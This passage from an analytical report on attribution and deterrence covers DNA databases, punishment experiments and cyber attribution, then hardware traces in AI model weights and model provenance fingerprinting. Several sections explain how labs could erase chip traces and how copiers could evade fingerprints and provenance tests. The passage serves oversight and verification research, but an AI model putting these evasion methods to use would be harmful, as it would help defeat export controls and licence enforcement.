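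The study followed 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 whom police had charged in the two years before or after the change. Registration reduced the share with a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent, from a base of about 15 percent. After three years the difference was 4.7 points from a base of 37.5 percent, and the evidence for it was weaker.

To isolate deterrence, Anker and her co-authors used the time it takes to analyse DNA. Police could expect to wait about four weeks for a result, so a database match almost certainly played no part in charges brought within three weeks of a crime. A drop in crimes with such fast charges must therefore come from deterrence. In the first year, registration reduced the share of men convicted after a fast charge by 43 percent. Convictions after slow charges hardly changed. If registration had only deterred crime, those convictions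 should have fallen too, so database matches must have been solving crimes that would otherwise have gone unpunished.

Anker and colleagues then scaled up their figures to include unsolved crimes. Over three years, an unregistered man would have committed 1.63 crimes on average. Registration prevented 0.52 of these, a fall of 32 percent, and led police to solve an extra 0.077 crimes per man. Measured against the original 1.63 crimes, that is an increase of 4.7 percentage points in a detection rate of 40 percent, so the chance of being caught rose by about 12 percent. Dividing one change by the other gives the elasticity of crime, meaning the percentage change in crime for each 1 percent increase in the chance of detection:

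elasticity = −32% / 12% ≈ −2.7

However, the extra detections came from the 1.11 crimes that each registered man still committed. Measured against those crimes, the chance of being caught rose by about 17 percent and the elasticity is roughly −1.8, so offenders responded strongly by either measure.

The method assumes that registration deters crimes that are solved quickly about as much as crimes that are solved slowly. If the two effects differed by 20 percent, the published elasticity would move only to −2.4 or −2.9. The estimates also depend on what offenders believe. A man who has given a sample knows that his risk has changed, but he may overestimate what DNA evidence can do, perhaps from watching crime dramas.

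### Did crime move elsewhere?

Registered men did not switch to other kinds of crime. In the first year, their convictions for violent, property and weapons offences all fell, and there was no clear change in sexual or other offences.

The evidence is less clear on whether unregistered people took their place. Total reported crime in Denmark fell by about 5 percent after the reform, and burglary by 5 to 10 percent, which suggests that few did. But the comparison is with the months just before the reform, so other causes may have contributed. In the United States, larger databases had no clear effect on burglary. Doleac suggests this may be because laboratories seldom analysed DNA from burglaries, or because burglars without a profile quickly replaced those who were deterred.

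Even if such replacement happened, it would not confirm that clearer evidence about one suspect emboldens others. In the Iranian example, Saudi Arabia attacked more because Iran could no longer tell Saudi attacks from Israeli ones. A burglar who moves into a deterred rival's territory takes an opportunity that the rival gave up, which cannot happen in the model. A database may even increase the risk for unregistered burglars, because if DNA from a crime scene matches nobody on file, the police can rule out the registered offenders and everyone else becomes more suspect.

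Doleac's study offers slight evidence of another effect in the model. As databases grew, arrests in newly reported crimes seemed to become slightly less likely, although most of the estimates could be due to chance. The offenders who were easiest to catch may have stopped offending, or police may have become more cautious about arresting people on older kinds of evidence, such as eyewitness testimony. Such caution would resemble the North Korean code snippet example, in which the lack of conclusive evidence makes weaker evidence less convincing. Some lawyers similarly believe in a "CSI effect", named after a television series, in which jurors come to expect good forensic evidence in every case, but Doleac describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. If either effect occurred, it was too weak to stop crime from falling.

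### Theft under judicial errors

Wrongful convictions are difficult to study with court records because most never come to light. In a laboratory, economists can set the error rates themselves. Rizzolli and Stanca had students in Milan decide whether to take €10 from another participant. Students whom the computer punished paid a €10 fine but kept anything they had stolen.

When there were no errors, stealing brought no profit, but 29 percent of the 48 students in the first study still stole. When half of all thieves escaped the fine, 81 percent stole. When the computer instead fined half of those who had not stolen, 87 percent stole. When both error rates were 25 percent, 77 percent stole. In all three cases, errors halved the difference between a thief's and a non-thief's chance of being fined, from 1 to 1/2, so the results support the prediction that false alarms and missed violations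 both weaken deterrence.

In a second study, 144 students made one decision each. Seventy-five percent of those facing wrongful acquittals stole, compared with 92 percent of those facing wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca traced the difference to the students' starting money, not to wrongful punishment being especially demoralising. Everyone had begun with €10, so an honest student whom the computer fined by mistake was left with nothing. When students facing wrongful acquittals started with nothing and those facing wrongful convictions started with €20, the pattern reversed, with 94 percent of the first group stealing and 78 percent of the second. The students were evidently risk-averse and cared more about their first €10 than their second.

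A computer imposed the fines at fixed rates, so this experiment tests only how suspects respond, not whether a defender at risk of punishing the wrong person would hold back.

### Punishers with unreliable evidence

Experiments in which participants punish one another can test the defender's side. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, assigned 339 students in Australia to groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and either kept them or contributed them to the group. A contribution gave each member 10 points, so the group gained but the contributor lost.

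In half the groups, players saw accurate records of who had contributed. In the others, a contributor had a 10 percent chance of appearing as a non-contributor. These records contained false alarms but no missed violations, since anyone who kept the tokens always appeared as a non-contributor. Some groups could not punish, while in others a player could spend one point to take 3 points from another member, or 6 in the strongest version.

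The first and last columns of figures below come from the experiment's averages. The middle two are calculated from those averages, assuming for simplicity that players punished only people whose record showed no contribution.

| Punishment | Records | Contributed | "No contribution" records that were true | Points spent per such record | Net earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | 28% | 100% | – | 22.8 |
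| None | Unreliable | 20% | 98% | – | 22.0 |
| 3 points | Accurate | 62% | 100% | 1.7 | 23.7 |
| 3 points | Unreliable | 48% | 92% | 2.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 points | Accurate | 88% | 100% | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 6 points | Unreliable | 80% | 71% | 2.3 | 23.5 |

Contributions were lower with unreliable records in all three settings, as the model predicts for false alarms, but the difference was statistically significant only with the strongest punishment. Players who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. They may have concluded that contributing no longer protected them, or they may have resented the punishment.

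The option to punish was least useful when the punishment was moderate and the evidence was unreliable. Players in those groups earned less than players in groups that could not punish, although a direct comparison of the group averages does not rule out chance. Stronger punishment brought earnings back up because more people contributed.

The middle columns give some support to the idea that punishers respond to the probability of guilt. With moderate punishment, 8 percent of the bad records were false, and players did not reduce their punishment. With strong punishment, so many people contributed that 29 percent of the bad records were false, and players spent about 40 percent less on punishing each one than they did when records were accurate. As in the model, good behaviour made the evidence less convincing. The calculation is rough, since it combines early and late rounds, and players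 sometimes punished people with clean records.

Later experiments have looked for ways to limit the damage from unreliable evidence. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, noted that imperfect information leads to more misdirected punishment and studied groups that could monitor their members. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than individual punishment, whether the records were accurate or unreliable. This is encouraging for coalitions whose members must agree before they retaliate, although the students in the experiment did not risk offending allies or starting a war.

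### Attribution in cyber conflict

Governments have used public accusations, indictments and sanctions against hackers for years. Hurel and Mott (2025) reviewed the debate on cyber deterrence for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and consulted eight experts. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, they write that it is still unclear whether deterrence measures have meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

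They also point out that cause and effect are hard to establish. If attacks fall after an indictment, the attacking state may have changed its priorities for other reasons. If recorded attacks rise, defenders may just be noticing more of them, a problem the Danish researchers solved by using the dates of charges. Hurel and Mott say attribution has become faster and more precise while malicious activity has kept increasing. This is some evidence against the view that better attribution deters by itself, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the improvement.

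Wargames can show what players would have done without threats. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus, in which players choose an action, hear any threats from the other players and may then change their minds. Deterrence counts as successful when a player abandons a planned attack after a threat. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a conventional one. But players facing a possible cyberattack made threats far less often, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable.

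These results weaken the claim that cyberattacks are inherently impossible to deter. They provide little evidence about attribution, because Booth and Reddie do not report varying how well players could identify an attacker. The researchers also caution that real policymakers may behave differently from players in a game.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran wargames on how the United States would respond to a deadly cyberattack. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, reports as its main finding that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. A government without one might hesitate even if it knew exactly who was responsible for an attack.

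### When evidence is not what is missing

Some analysts think governments lack the will to punish more than they lack evidence. *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), calls cyber deterrence a question of political resolve and gives espionage as an example. States treat foreign spying as a crime but also spy themselves, so they avoid imposing harsh penalties that they do not want to face in return.

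Baliga and colleagues' model excludes this problem by assuming that y, the value of correct punishment, is never negative. If retaliation would provoke enough trouble to make y −0.1, the punishment threshold, 1 − y, would be 110 percent, which no evidence could reach.

However, evidence can affect resolve, because a government that wants to act may first need to persuade its allies or its own public, and clear proof can make that easier. Siebens and Pytlak recommend shared standards of evidence and more transparent attribution. Forensic improvements probably matter most for attacks that a government would be willing to punish if it could make a convincing case, and may change very little for routine espionage.

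### Why courts are a favourable case

The success of DNA databases does not show that better attribution would work equally well between states. Courts resemble the committed defender, whom more informative evidence cannot hurt, because they convict and sentence people under rules set before the crime. A government, however, usually decides after each attack whether to retaliate.

A court can also enforce its sentence, and a convicted burglar cannot retaliate against the state as another government can. Finally, police deal with thousands of similar crimes, so offenders can learn from experience how risky crime has become, and economists can compare large groups of offenders. Serious cyberattacks by states are rarer and less alike, so attackers may be slow to notice that a defender's forensics have improved, and researchers have little to compare.

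*Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) reports experiments that compared a central punisher, which is more like a court, with players who punished one another, which is more like relations between states. When information was moderately unreliable, punishment among the players escalated and badly reduced the group's efficiency, although cooperation lasted longer. People who had cooperated were often punished only when players punished one another. With perfect or extremely unreliable information, the two systems performed about the same overall.

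### Predictions without a direct test

None of the studies here tests whether clearer evidence about one suspect emboldens others. One suspect can hide behind another's violations only when the evidence could point to either of them. A DNA match identifies one person and does not make other people's crimes harder to recognise. In the Milan experiment each thief faced a separate risk of punishment, and in the Australian experiment a player's record contained no information about anyone else's behaviour.

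The researchers also did not test the prediction that a partly reliable mark of guilt can increase violations. Doleac's hint about cautious police concerns one step in that argument, but crime fell as the databases grew. None of the researchers checked whether a defender would deter more by overlooking violations it cannot attribute.

An experiment could test the effect on other suspects with two possible thieves and a punisher who earns money for punishing the right one and loses money for punishing the wrong one. The experimenter would make some of the first thief's crimes that used to go unnoticed look like the second thief's, and tell everyone about the change. If the model is right, the second thief should steal more. Repeating the experiment without telling the thieves would show whether they can work out from the punishments alone that stealing has become safer, which is probably closer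 to how states learn about one another's forensics.

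## Compute records and hardware traces

The records left by a large AI training run mostly identify a chip, a building or a paying customer, and an investigator usually has to infer from them who trained which model.

### What a training run leaves behind

Chipmakers, distributors and data centres hold sales and shipping records, which prove that somebody bought a number of chips for delivery to an address, but not where the chips went next. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers installed Nvidia chips in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, then dismantled them and shipped them to China after they had passed inspection by companies developing server equipment. Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI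 Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If the report is right, the inspection was accurate when it took place but did not catch the later violation.

Sales records can also show who bought hardware without showing who owns the buyer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried Chinese companies had legally bought servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The loophole appeared after the administration revised its export rules in May 2025, and new guidance in 2026 was meant to close it.

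Repeated location checks could reveal a chip that moves after an inspection. Each check must identify the chip that responds, because an owner could otherwise leave one chip in the declared building to respond for the rest. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tested whether graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, differ enough to tell apart. It ran the same short function on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. Results from the same GPU were generally more alike than results from different GPUs, but the same GPU occasionally gave a very different result.

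Such outliers would cause false alarms, because an honest owner's chip would appear to be missing. If 1 percent of readings were outliers, a daily check of 10,000 chips would raise 100 false alarms a day unless the inspector repeated the test. There would also be about 50 million pairs of chips that the test could confuse, compared with only 276 among the 24 GPUs.

Cloud companies know who pays for an account and log how many chips it uses and for how long. These records can connect a training run to a customer, but the customer may be a front company, and a log of chip hours does not show what the chips computed. Until November 2026, US law also gave providers less reason to ask who was using their chips. China Money Network quotes the investor Stephen Wu saying that export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen could lawfully log in to GPUs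 in Malaysia.

Power-use records held by electricity companies and data-centre operators can expose an undeclared site, but they cannot distinguish training from other computation. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, drew 2 kilowatts, a run on 3,000 chips would need 6 megawatts, which a large data centre could easily absorb. A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that researchers at Google DeepMind had greatly reduced the bandwidth this kind of training needs, which further reduces the need for a single vast data centre.

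The developer keeps the training logs, which record the data, settings and intermediate versions of a model. They are the most detailed records and the easiest to withhold or falsify. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training to check that it leads from one saved version to the next, but the result may differ slightly on other hardware or software. Logs also help little with a run the developer never declared. Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps as well. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable public sign of the training chips for more than 40 percent of the models it analysed.

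Proposals for verifying training runs usually combine these sources. A list in Clark's newsletter includes tracking sales of consumer chips, setting computing thresholds above which stricter rules apply, inspecting laboratories and placing auditors inside AI companies. The list also includes hardware that can run finished models but not train new ones, which would be deterrence by denial.

### Reading the hardware from the weights

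A finished model can contain evidence of the chips its developer used. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It concluded that four Chinese labs had started six models on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's successor to its Hopper generation. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

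| Model with a Blackwell trace | Lab | Released | Processor cores | Earlier model with a Hopper trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 148 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 152 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 148 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 152 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | 152 | Ling-3.0-flash |
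| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 152 | Kimi K2.5 |

The evidence comes from the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Before training, software sets them to random-looking values calculated from an input called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same values.

A GPU speeds up this work by dividing it among parallel threads, each of which produces its own sequence of numbers. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, how the work is divided affects the result. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) notes that PyTorch reserves half of its number generator's counter for managing parallel work. A simplified case with three or four threads shows why the chip matters. A1 is the first number in thread A's sequence, A2 the second, and so on.

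| Position in the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 |

The sequences are identical, but their values go to different places from the fourth position on. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the figures for real chips. A large enough task uses 2,048 threads per processor core, so Hopper chips with 132 cores use 270,336 threads, and Blackwell chips use 303,104 (148 cores) or 311,296 (152 cores). By the logic of the table, the first 270,336 values are the same on all of these chips, and the later ones reveal the number of cores.

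Training then changes most weights, but some barely move. A model has a row of weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the rows for those that never occur in the training data keep their starting values almost exactly. The other weights still resemble their starting values, but less closely.

Two unrelated studies support this principle. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that statistical tests could still match trained models to their own starting values, even after further training on other data. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes small networks in which each training step multiplied the otherwise untouched weights by 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷, shrinking them by 0.02 percent over 392 steps. The AI model Astra reversed that shrinkage step by step. In other tasks, it recovered the random seed from weights that training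 had left unchanged, and in two of these it found the seed after 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion trials.

DePue's search was similar but also had to find the number of threads. He tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout and chose the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern in each model. He then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had kept out of the search.

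Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that he also repeated the process on real chips for two models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 closely reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows, 445 of them exactly, while a Hopper H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a Blackwell GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

### How strong the match is

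A search through trillions of combinations will find some good matches by accident. Unemployment Labs measured each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds random variation. In pure noise, a result above 7.3 sigma turns up about once in 6 trillion tries, and the study estimated that the best chance match would reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and even the weakest individual test reached 20.

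These figures rule out coincidence but not a systematic mistake, such as confusing two chips that produce the same layout. Checks against known hardware are better at detecting that kind of mistake. For 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, the method agreed with the disclosure every time. This is encouraging, although a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get 24 in a row right about 8 percent of the time.

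The one known alternative is the AMD MI300X, a rival chip, which gives the same layouts when a developer configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue tested this possibility for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by checking 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips compute slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's values in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, though DePue considers AMD very unlikely. The United States also restricts exports of the MI300X to China, so the labs would have used restricted hardware either way.

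Antipov wrote that, as of 16 November, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. DePue published code and sample weights so that others could repeat some of the comparisons, but Jones (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that releasing these is not the same as an independent replication.

In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. The Decoder reported in *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. When a White House official accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips for Kimi K3, Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

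### What the trace leaves open

The trace shows which kind of chip generated a model's starting values. A lab could generate those values on one system and train the model on another. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code contains both Hopper and Blackwell traces, with a small Blackwell part added to Hopper-era weights. The Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on banned chips* therefore goes further than the evidence, and the study sometimes uses "Blackwell-trained" as shorthand. The inference is still reasonable, because a lab with access to faster chips would normally want to train on them.

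The six models may also be only five separate cases, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training. Anyone who builds on another lab's published weights inherits the trace, so an investigator has to know what a model was built from before blaming its publisher.

The estimates of scale are much less certain than the matches. Unemployment Labs divided the computation each model needed by what one chip can do in a run of typical length at 35 percent of its maximum speed. This gave 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for Kimi K3, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000, and 500 to 600 for MiniMax-M3, with a range of 200 to 2,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the calculation assumes that the labs trained each new model on the type of chip they started it on.

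The study also does not establish where the chips were, how the labs gained access to them or whether anyone broke the law. Smuggled and lawfully rented chips would leave the same trace. US officials have alleged several routes. The official who spoke to Reuters believed that DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia. According to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

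### The November 2026 rule and the Megaspeed listing

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a 132-page rule on AI chips in overseas data centres. A rule of that length was almost certainly in preparation before DePue published his study four days earlier, and officials had worried about overseas purchases since at least June.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule now requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain these licences.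 The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies headquartered in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, which would include chips they use remotely in overseas data centres.

Much of the rules' likely effect is denial. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, expect them to slow Chinese model development and report that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

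In late November the Commerce Department also added Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips, and six affiliates to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies now need a federal licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Shilov (2026) questioned whether the measure still made sense in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

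There is reason to doubt that listing Megaspeed will deter other intermediaries. The company had reportedly already made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China. The listing can block new purchases but cannot bring back chips that have already left. Its value as a deterrent depends on whether other intermediaries now expect the same treatment before they have made their money.

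### The case in the model

In Baliga and colleagues' model, a signal widens the punishment gap only if a violation makes the signal more likely. Suppose 80 percent of models from labs using smuggled chips show a Blackwell trace, but so do 40 percent of models from law-abiding labs, because many of those labs rent Blackwell chips abroad. If the US government initially considers a lab equally likely to be smuggling or not, a trace raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 67 percent. A government that punishes only when that probability reaches 70 percent would not punish the lab.

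Suppose a new rule also bans unlicensed rental, and only 4 percent of models from law-abiding labs still show the trace. If violators are as common as before and leave the trace as often, the probability of guilt is 40 in 42, or 95 percent. Punishing every trace would make the punishment rate 76 percentage points higher for violators than for law-abiding labs, instead of 40. The change in the law makes the trace much stronger evidence of guilt, even though the forensic method is the same.

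In practice the November rule will help less than this. Investigators cannot tell from the weights when a lab generated them, so a lab can say that it started a new model before the rule took effect. The licensing duties also fall largely on sellers and data centres, whereas the trace points to the lab that used the chips. If the defender wants to punish the smuggler or the cloud company, the trace provides a lead but does not identify either of them.

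The method is unlikely to embolden other labs the way Iran's ambiguous new evidence emboldened Saudi Arabia. Each published model contains its own evidence, so a trace in DeepSeek's weights does not make one in Moonshot's harder to interpret.

### Does an older trace suggest innocence?

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all showed Hopper traces. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and the model's published weights contain no Nvidia trace.

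Suppose a government considers a lab equally likely to train on Blackwell or not, and one in five Blackwell users generates its models' starting values on older Hopper machines. Of 100 such labs, 50 use Blackwell, and 10 of those show a Hopper trace. All 50 of the other labs show one too. A lab with a Hopper trace is therefore only 17 percent likely to be using Blackwell (10 in 60), down from 50 percent. This reasoning is fairly sound for models released before the study, because few developers would have thought to disguise their starting values.

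A Hopper trace becomes weaker evidence of innocence as labs learn about the method. If four in five Blackwell users started their models on older machines, a lab with a Hopper trace would be 44 percent likely (40 in 90) to be using Blackwell, and the trace would be almost no evidence of innocence. A government that still treated the trace as clearing the lab might disregard sales records or intelligence it would otherwise have acted on, much as a missing code snippet can protect North Korean hackers.

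Even a genuine Hopper trace does not prove that a lab obeyed the law, because the H800, H100 SXM and H200 all leave the same trace. The United States banned sales of the H200 to China until it loosened the restrictions in 2026. A lab may also use Blackwell chips for unpublished models. Tencent and Alibaba's warnings about the new rules suggest that they were at least counting on better chips or overseas data centres, whatever they used to start their published models.

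### Avoiding the test

The method works only on models with public weights. A lab that keeps its weights private faces no extra risk from it, so the new evidence partly penalises openness. Some labs might stop publishing their weights, though they would lose the outside users and developers that open models attract.

A lab that still wants to publish can generate the starting values on an older GPU or an ordinary processor, then copy them to the chips used for training. This would cost very little compared with the training. Overwriting the unused vocabulary rows would remove the clearest traces, although fainter ones would remain elsewhere. In February, the official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before its next release. April's V4 models still had this sign, perhaps because nobody at DeepSeek knew about it.

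If the trace is as easy to remove as it seems, careful violators will soon remove it, and the method will deter hardly anyone from using Blackwell chips in future models. By publishing the method, DePue gave the public evidence about past models but made evasion more likely. But the labs cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded, and investigators may find other traces in them that nobody yet knows how to remove. That possibility could deter a cautious lab even after this method stops working.

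### Which errors the records reduce

Each kind of record helps mainly with one or two of the three errors, and some can make another error worse.

| Record | Error it mainly reduces | Error that remains or may grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location checks | Missed violations, when chips leave their declared site | False alarms from faulty readings; misidentification if a front company is the buyer |
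| Cloud identity and usage logs | Misidentification, by connecting a run to a customer; false alarms, by showing that a rental was licensed | Missed violations at providers that keep poor records |
| Power use | Missed violations at undeclared sites | False alarms from other heavy computation |
| Training logs | False alarms, when an honest developer can show what it ran | Missed violations, because a developer can hide a run |
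| Traces in published weights | Missed violations by labs that publish weights | False alarms from lawful access; misidentification of a model built on another lab's weights |

Traces and cloud logs are more useful together. An investigator can use a Blackwell trace to identify which lab's cloud accounts to examine. If the logs show that the lab rented the chips under a licence, the investigator can clear it of smuggling. If no provider has a record of such a rental, smuggling becomes more likely.

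## Model fingerprints and usage logs

A company can copy another's model by downloading or stealing its weights and training them further. It can also distil the model by training a new one on its answers, which doesn't require access to the weights. Further training may leave many of the original's billions of weights barely changed, whereas a distilled model reproduces only some of the original's behaviour. A test that reliably detects one kind of copying may therefore miss the other entirely.

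*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a typical case. A start-up downloads a model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) and claims to have built it from scratch, which lets it ignore the licence. Many licences permit fine-tuning, so an investigator who proves that one model was derived from another still has to show that the copier broke the terms.

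### Comparing weights

If both sets of weights are available, an investigator can compare them directly. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of hidden units, each of which performs a small calculation. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Unit 17 of one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 of a model that started from different random values, but it does resemble unit 17 of its own fine-tuned copy.

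*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. It gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models were unrelated. The test found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the same design. In one of the related pairs, the second model had been made by training the first on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its original training used.

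Simpler comparisons do worse after such heavy training. In *AttnDiff* (2026), two measures of weight similarity stayed above 0.99 for lightly fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 but fell to about 0.5 for the same heavily trained model.

A copier can defeat the numbering test by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that realigns the units before comparing them. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated related models from 141 unrelated pairs, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. Neither test is meant to catch distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random values, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent.

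### Planted fingerprints

Many suspect models are available only through online services that keep the weights private. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before release. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the developer trains its model to give a set answer to a secret prompt. If somebody else's service later gives the same answer to that prompt, it probably runs on a copy of the model.

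Fine-tuning a model can erase such a fingerprint, and so can merging its weights with another model's. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both report that fine-tuning erased fingerprints whose secret answers were chosen with a cryptographic function. After merging, instructional fingerprints disappeared quickly in the *KinGuard* experiments but held up much better in the *DNF* experiments. The two teams used different models and merging methods, so a developer can't assume that a fingerprint that survived one trial will survive another.

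Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, replaced the secret prompt with a habit. They trained models to end their answers to mathematics questions with sentences of a particular grammatical and logical structure. To test a suspect, the developer asks 100 ordinary mathematics questions and counts the answers with that structure. Sun and colleagues estimated that an unmarked model produces it by chance at most 2.95 percent of the time, and set the threshold as follows:

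100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22

A count above 22 should occur in fewer than one unmarked model in 1,000. Marked models scored between 96 and 100, and the fingerprint survived four kinds of fine-tuning. It also passed to students, which are models trained on another model's answers. A student scored 57 when 50 of its 1,000 training answers came from mathematics questions. Five rival fingerprints failed every distillation test. However, the copiers in these experiments did not know what structure to look for, and one who found out could rewrite the answers before training on them.

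### A fingerprint that nobody has to plant

Developers usually train a model on text in a random order, and the model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this difference as a fingerprint in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A model built on the same weights inherits the fingerprint, which an independently trained model should not share. Their test has four steps.

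1. The developer draws a random sample of its training passages and notes when its model saw each one.
2. It obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage.
3. It divides this by the probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. It ranks the passages by this ratio and by their position in training, and calculates how closely the two rankings agree.

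The test statistic is a rank correlation:

ρ = correlation between the ranks of P(passage | suspect) / P(passage | reference) and the ranks of the passages' positions in training

If the models are unrelated, ρ should be close to zero, and ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)) follows a known distribution, where n is the number of passages. The developer can therefore convert ρ into a p-value and choose the rate of false alarms. Real copies show correlations of only about 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If ρ = 0.02, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 26 percent of the time with 1,000 passages, but only about once in 8 billion tries with 100,000.

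Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 public models descended from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. With a cut-off that allowed one false alarm in 10,000, it would have missed three, or 7 percent. Those three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had escaped detection only by damaging the models. The test also showed that one of the Pythia models had been trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

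Some of the 41 models were made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. This is a fairly mild form of merging, because all the versions may share the same ancestor. Distillation is a harder case because the student model never receives the original weights. Any trace of the training order would reach it only through the original model's outputs and would probably be much weaker.

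An outsider can't run the test without knowing the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

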